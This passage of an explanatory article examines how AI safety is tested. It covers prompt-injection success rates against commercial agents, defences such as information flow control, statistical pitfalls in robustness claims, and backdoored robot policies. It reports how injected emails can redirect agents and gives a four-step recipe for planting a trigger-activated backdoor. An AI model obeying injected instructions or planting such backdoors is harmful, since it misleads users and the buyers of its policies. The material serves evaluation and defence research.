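Results were much better on computer use, where Shade succeeded in only 2 of 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1. For browsers, Anthropic used 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. Attacks succeeded in 10 scenarios without safeguards and in none with the probes and a second filter that blocks dangerous tool calls. An earlier test with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios led to The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By the calculation used for robots, finding no successful attacks in 110 independent scenarios rules out only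 failure rates above about 2.7 percent. Red-teamers had also developed the attacks against the older Opus 4.7, not against the new safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on all its injection tests.

In OpenAI's tests, indirect injection succeeded far more often than direct injection, where the user types the malicious instruction. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI's own automated attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in about 0.05 percent of direct attacks and 3.77 percent of indirect ones. At 3.77 percent, 18 independent attempts would give an attacker about an even chance of succeeding at least once. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6 Sol resisted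 99.99 percent of direct attacks and 97.13 percent of indirect ones. The two companies use different attackers and scenarios, so nobody can rank their models from these numbers.

Outside the developers' own reports, the security company PromptArmor tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. In its *FrontierBreach*, attacks succeeded against leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

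So far these weaknesses have led to few known incidents. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, still ranks prompt injection as the greatest risk for applications built on language models. A low number of incidents is weak evidence of safety, because the count depends on how many attackers have tried and how many victims noticed.

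### Training on known injections

Developers often collect injections that work and train the model to resist them. Nasr and colleagues' results for MetaSecAlign show that this may achieve little against new attacks, as with the adversarial training of robots. They point out that in image classification, the training that worked involved continually searching for new attacks against the current version of the model.

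Collecting more attacks doesn't necessarily help. In an experiment Zorz describes, researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm ran two automated attack tools on a small model, Qwen3-4B, across 560 tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69 percent of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33 percent and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had been trained on.

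In the worst case, attacks succeeded against the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and against the other copy in 11. With only 40 tasks, chance could explain the gap, but the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups the researchers tried. They think the tools find one trick that works and reword it thousands of times, so a larger collection adds many variations but few new techniques.

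Their own system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and rewards the attack tool for finding new ones. It also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. After training, standard attacks worked less than 0.5 percent of the time on average. Attackers that rewrote their text over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 4 of 40 tasks, which the researchers had picked because simple attacks worked there on the untrained model. That is still a large improvement, but the low rate under standard attacks would have been misleading on its own. The trained Qwen3-4B also completed 65 percent of ordinary tasks, up from 62 percent before training.

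### Limiting what untrusted text can trigger

A different approach is to assume that some injections will get through and limit what they can do. Microsoft's FIDES uses information flow control to block indirect injection with fixed rules, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

Information flow control, an old idea in computer security, uses software outside the model to label every piece of data as trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. A fixed rule checks the labels before each tool call. For example, the rule might allow a payment only if the account number came from the user. If an email persuades the model to pay a stranger, the rule blocks the payment because the account number came from the email.

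Such a rule doesn't have to recognise an attack, so rewording the email doesn't help the attacker. If the labels are right and the rule covers every route to a payment, the guarantee holds for any text, which makes it a kind of certificate that needs no ε. A filter that uses a neural network to judge tool calls offers no such guarantee, because an attacker may find text that misleads both the agent and the filter.

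The guarantee covers only the actions in the rule. An attacker could still distort a summary or hide an important message without breaking a rule about payments. The rule also blocks some legitimate work. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice that arrived by email, the account number has to come from untrusted text, so the software must either refuse or ask the user to confirm it. A test therefore still needs to score the agent on the user's task. It should also count how often the agent stops to ask, since a user who has to approve everything may stop reading the requests.

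## What can a test say about the method that produced the policy?

A test attacks one policy, but readers often take the result to apply to the training method. If a company reads that a method withstands observation attacks and uses it to train its own policy, that policy is still untested.

The table separates three claims that reports often run together.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
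| This policy is safe under this attacker | Enough episodes with that policy and that attacker |
| This policy is safe under every attacker in the threat model | A certificate or, as weaker support, a wide search by attackers tuned to the policy |
| This method reliably produces such policies | The same search on many policies, each trained from scratch |

One damaging attack disproves the claim that a policy is safe against every attacker, but the method that produced the policy may still usually work, because the training run may have been unlucky.

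For a claim about a method, the sample size is the number of policies trained, regardless of how many episodes each one completes. Suppose a developer trains five policies, attacks each for 50 episodes and sees no violations. The 250 episodes provide a lot of evidence about those five policies, but they come from only five training runs. By the calculation used earlier for episodes, five passes out of five show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the method fails in at most 45 percent of runs. If 21 policies are trained and all pass, that limit falls to 13 percent, and with 59 it falls to 5 percent.

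The search by Andam and colleagues took 1,382 CPU-hours per policy. Repeating it on 21 policies from one method would take about 29,000 CPU-hours for a single simulated robot, and few researchers have that much computing time.

### Variation between training runs

Two runs of the same method can differ because of the random seed, the number that determines a network's initial parameters and the random choices made during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of one algorithm on HalfCheetah that differed only in their seeds. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the group averages differed significantly in a standard statistical test (p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split this way in 126 ways, so this example doesn't show how often such a difference occurs.

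Robustness can vary far more between training seeds than ordinary performance does. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks to classify handwritten digits, using different seeds and reaching about 99.4 percent accuracy with each. They then tried to prove, for 100 images, that no change of up to 0.007 per pixel could alter the network's answer. The share of images with a proof averaged 54 percent, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points between networks. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.06 points, so measuring accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

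Averages can hide the same problem in safety tests. Liu and colleagues trained five Car-Run policies with a smoothness penalty computed from maximum-reward attacks. Under the maximum-cost attack, the average cost was 25.7 and the standard deviation 51.5. The figures would be almost exactly the same if a fifth of the episodes had a cost of 129 and the rest had none. The bad episodes could all come from one training run, which would mean that the method usually works but occasionally fails badly, or they could occur in every run, which would mean that none of the five policies is safe. Reporting results separately for each run would distinguish these cases.

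An attacker's results also depend on its random seed. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* trains each of its 432 configurations of the PA-AD attack three times.

### Reporting the best run or the median run

Suppose policies trained with method A always crash in 15 percent of episodes under attack, while those trained with method B crash in either 10 or 40 percent, with equal chances, depending on the seed. If a researcher trains five policies with each method and reports only the lowest crash rate, the result for A will be 15 percent and the result for B will almost certainly be 10 percent, because the chance that all five B policies have the higher rate is 1 in 32. B looks better, but its average crash rate is 25 percent, and a company that trains one policy with it has an even chance of getting one that crashes in 40 percent of episodes.

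The best result also tends to improve with more runs, so a method can look better just because its developers had more computing time.

Choosing the best run is reasonable if the claim is only about the chosen policy and the company receives that policy. Le and Cao object that this treats the seed as a setting to tune on the test data, and that a lucky network may lose its lead on new data. In their digit experiment, the lead held up, with a correlation of at least 0.97 between the networks' results on two halves of the images. In a second experiment, on images of frost on Mars, the correlation fell as low as 0.31. These correlations are rough, with ten networks and 50 images in each half, but they show that a lead should be checked on new data.

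Zhang and colleagues tried to report a typical run in their 2021 experiments. They attacked all 21 policies for each method with random noise, the critic-based attack, the maximal action difference attack and Robust Sarsa. They ranked the policies by their lowest reward, chose the median one, and then trained learned attackers against it. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* also uses the median seed in some of its comparisons.

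Andam and colleagues reported their best policy instead. Their results show how robust a policy each method can produce after searching many settings, while the 2021 results are closer to what one more run with well-chosen settings would produce. Neither set of results shows how often a run fails. Half of all runs do worse than the median, and for a method like B, the median of five policies is as likely to be 40 percent as 10 percent. A developer who has to meet a safety standard would learn more from the share of runs that miss it.

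### Attackers that played no part in the choice

Developers also choose between checkpoints, which are copies of a policy saved during training. Zhang and colleagues used Robust Sarsa to attack five checkpoints of their most heavily defended Hopper policy.

| Share of training completed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward without an attack | 3,440 | 1,161 | 3,013 | 3,569 | 3,291 |
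| Reward under Robust Sarsa | 716 | 631 | 1,089 | 3,181 | 2,244 |

Choosing the fourth checkpoint instead of the last would have raised the reported reward under attack by 42 percent. That checkpoint may be more robust in general, or it may only do better against this attack.

Extending the invented example shows the danger. Suppose there are two kinds of attack, X and Y. Under each, a policy's crash rate is equally likely to be 10 or 40 percent of episodes, and its rates under X and Y are independent. A researcher trains five policies, attacks them all with X and releases the one that crashes least. On average, the released policy crashes in about 11 percent of episodes under X and 25 percent under Y, so against Y it is no better than a policy picked at random.

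Testing the policy again with X on new roads would not reveal this. The researcher needs a held-out attacker, meaning a kind of attack that nobody used to train or select the policy. The held-out attacker should still train against the released policy. If its results lead the developer to release a different policy, the next test needs another held-out attacker.

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* met only part of this requirement. The study trained four simulated robots to reach their goals on a small grid without blocking one another. At regular intervals it measured their success under one-step and ten-step gradient attacks and kept the checkpoint with the best average. The final test used new maps and 21 attack settings. Ten of these used the same two gradient attacks at various budgets, and the other eleven used random sensor faults, so the policy faced no new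 kind of calculated attack. In the worst setting, 59.2 percent of the robots reached their goals, compared with 2.5 percent for robots without robust training.

The study repeated the ten-step attack from five random starting points to check that it was strong enough. At a budget of 0.20, the undefended robots succeeded 72.5 percent of the time, whereas a single gradient step with the same budget had reduced their success rate to 2.5 percent. The check therefore used the much weaker of the two attacks, and it provides little evidence of how the hardened robots would do against a learned attacker.

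The study then trained the selected checkpoint further, with an extra term that rewards a larger certified radius. Three seeds gave worst-case success rates of 72.5, 75.8 and 84.2 percent. All three runs began from one checkpoint, so the spread doesn't include variation from the training that produced that checkpoint. The study also reports that the further training raised average success under attack by 2.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.4 to 4.9. That interval comes from resampling the 21 attack settings, so it doesn't measure how much the gain would vary if someone repeated the training.

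### Policies that are safe because they do nothing

A robot that stands still rarely breaks a speed limit or leaves a safe region, so it can get a false pass, meaning that it passes a safety test without being able to do its job. Liu and colleagues' results include two examples, the drone that hardly moved and the ants trained on the Circle task with two versions of the smoothness penalty. The ants failed at the task, with average rewards of 0.65 and 0.63 compared with 187 without robust training, but their safety cost was zero under the adaptive, maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks.

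Liu and colleagues exclude any policy whose reward without an attack is less than 30 percent of the undefended policy's. They rightly ignore reward under attack, which can fall because a robot sensibly stops when its readings look wrong.

However, they applied the rule to averages over five training runs. If two runs earn the full reward and three earn nothing, the average is 40 percent and the method passes. Its average cost also looks good, because three of the five robots never move. Something like this may have happened on Ant-Run, where one version of the smoothness penalty had an average reward of 383 with a standard deviation of 257. Applying the rule to each run separately would prevent this problem.

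The 30 percent threshold is also arbitrary. A delivery robot that completes a third of its deliveries would pass, though few companies would want it. Developers can choose a better minimum based on what the task requires, as long as they do so before seeing the results.

### Crediting the parts of a framework

A deployed system may combine a robustly trained policy with a filter that caps the robot's speed, a detector for false readings and a fallback that stops the robot after an alarm. A test of the complete system can show that it is unsafe, but if the system does well, the test can't show which part is responsible. To find out, testers remove the parts one at a time and run a new attack on each version.

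The invented figures below show why both steps matter. Each is the percentage of episodes with a violation.

| Version | Attacker trained on the complete system | New attacker for each version |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 4 | 4 |
| Without detector and fallback | 4 | 30 |
| Without speed filter | 5 | 7 |
| Without robust training | 5 | 6 |
| Without speed filter or robust training | 12 | 45 |

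The old attacker makes the detector look useless because it learned to make only small changes that the detector misses, and it keeps making them after the detector is removed. Without the detector, a new attacker can make larger changes and causes violations in 30 percent of episodes.

When removed one at a time, the speed filter and the robust training each seem to add little, because either one makes up for the loss of the other. A test has to remove both to show how much the system depends on them. The detector and the fallback also have to be tested as a pair, because the detector has no effect unless the fallback responds to it.

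Andam and colleagues trained new attackers for every policy when they compared methods with and without the smoothness penalty. Adding the penalty to Radial helped far more on Walker2d than on Hopper, but each result comes from one selected policy, so part of either gain may be due to luck.

Testers can also swap one part of a training method for another instead of removing it. Liu and colleagues trained some policies on runs under the maximum-cost attack, and others with that attack only in a smoothness penalty. On Car-Circle, the first group was far safer under the maximum-cost attack. Both kinds of training used the same attack, so the difference must come from how they used it.

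In the path-finding study, the further training introduced the new term, but it also added 50,000 steps, raised the share of attacked observations from 30 to 40 percent and made the exploration bonus five times as large. Any of these changes could have produced some of the gain. Repeating the further training with the new term's weight set to zero would separate the term's effect from that of the other changes.

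### What false observations cannot reveal

An attacker that maximises safety cost searches only for harm that the cost measures. If a developer's cost counts collisions with cars but not with bicycles, the attacker isn't optimised to steer the car towards cyclists, and the test won't count a collision with one if it happens. A certificate based on the same cost has the same gap. Testers can reduce this risk by writing their own definition of a violation, for example from accident reports, instead of reusing the one from training.

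Observation attacks leave the dynamics unchanged, so physical changes such as icy roads need a separate test. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* describes RARL, a training method in which an attacker learns to apply disturbances that reduce the policy's reward. A tester could train the same kind of attacker against a finished policy.

A test of the finished policy does not measure harm done during training. If a physical robot practises for 10,000 episodes and crashes in 2 percent of them, it has crashed 200 times, even if the finished policy never crashes. Adversarial training could increase this harm because it deliberately misleads the robot while it is learning. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that having to attack the robot during data collection could make their method expensive in the real world.

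### Backdoored policies

A policy can also behave well in tests because someone designed it to. Companies sometimes download a trained policy or pay another firm to train one, which gives whoever trained it the chance to plant a backdoor. In *PNAct*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in policies for simulated robots that had to reach a goal while avoiding eight hazards. Each environment also contained five vases, and the trigger was one vase in the centre with the other four around it in a cross.

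1. Train one policy to reach the goal safely and another to maximise reward without regard to safety.
2. Run the policy that will carry the backdoor, usually with the vases in random positions and at regular intervals with the vases in the trigger arrangement.
3. In normal episodes, train it to act like the safe policy and unlike the unsafe one.
4. In triggered episodes, do the reverse.

The table gives average reward and cost over 100 episodes for a simple robot called Point. The safety limit was 25. The honest policy was trained with TRPO-Lagrangian, a standard safe reinforcement learning algorithm that also produced the safe policy in step 1. The trigger appeared in about one in five of the backdoored policy's training episodes.

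| Policy | Random vases, reward / cost | Trigger arrangement, reward / cost |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 22.5 / 28.2 | 22.2 / 31.4 |
| Backdoored | 21.0 / 22.9 | 24.3 / 55.2 |

With random vases, the backdoored policy meets the safety limit and the honest one does not, so a buyer who compared them in a normal test might well choose the backdoored one. When the vases are placed in the trigger arrangement, the backdoored policy's safety cost more than doubles. The same arrangement hardly affects the honest policy, so it is not especially dangerous in itself. The backdoored policy's reward rises slightly under the trigger, so watching reward would not reveal the problem.

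Guo and colleagues tried 45 combinations of robot, algorithm and trigger frequency. In 40 of them, the policy stayed within the limit in normal episodes and exceeded it in triggered ones without losing reward. In the other five, triggered episodes were rare in training.

The sensor readings in this attack are accurate, because the vases really are in those positions. Someone with access to the room can trigger it without calculating a perturbation or touching the robot's software. Ordinary testing is very unlikely to trigger it by accident. Suppose each vase lands at random in an area of 4 by 4 metres, and the trigger works only if a vase is within 10 centimetres of each of the five spots. The chance in any one episode is about 1 in 300 billion. An observation attack with a small ε wouldn't help, since it can move the reported vases only slightly from their actual positions. A cost-seeking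 attacker with a budget of several metres might find the arrangement, but few tests allow a budget that large.

The person who trains a policy may not be the one who planted its backdoor. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026), the policy picks up the backdoor while training in a simulator. One of the resulting policies drives a car through an intersection and normally waits for another car to turn. When the trigger is present, the policy begins to stop, then drives on and hits the other car.

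*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a dishonest trainer could build a classifier that is indistinguishable from a robust one, even though every input has a small perturbation that changes the answer. The trainer keeps a secret method for finding these perturbations. The result concerns classifiers, and a supplier need not build a robot's policy this way, but it means that a failed search for attacks can't establish that an untrusted supplier's network is robust. A buyer could instead retrain the policy from scratch, using code and a simulator from sources it trusts.
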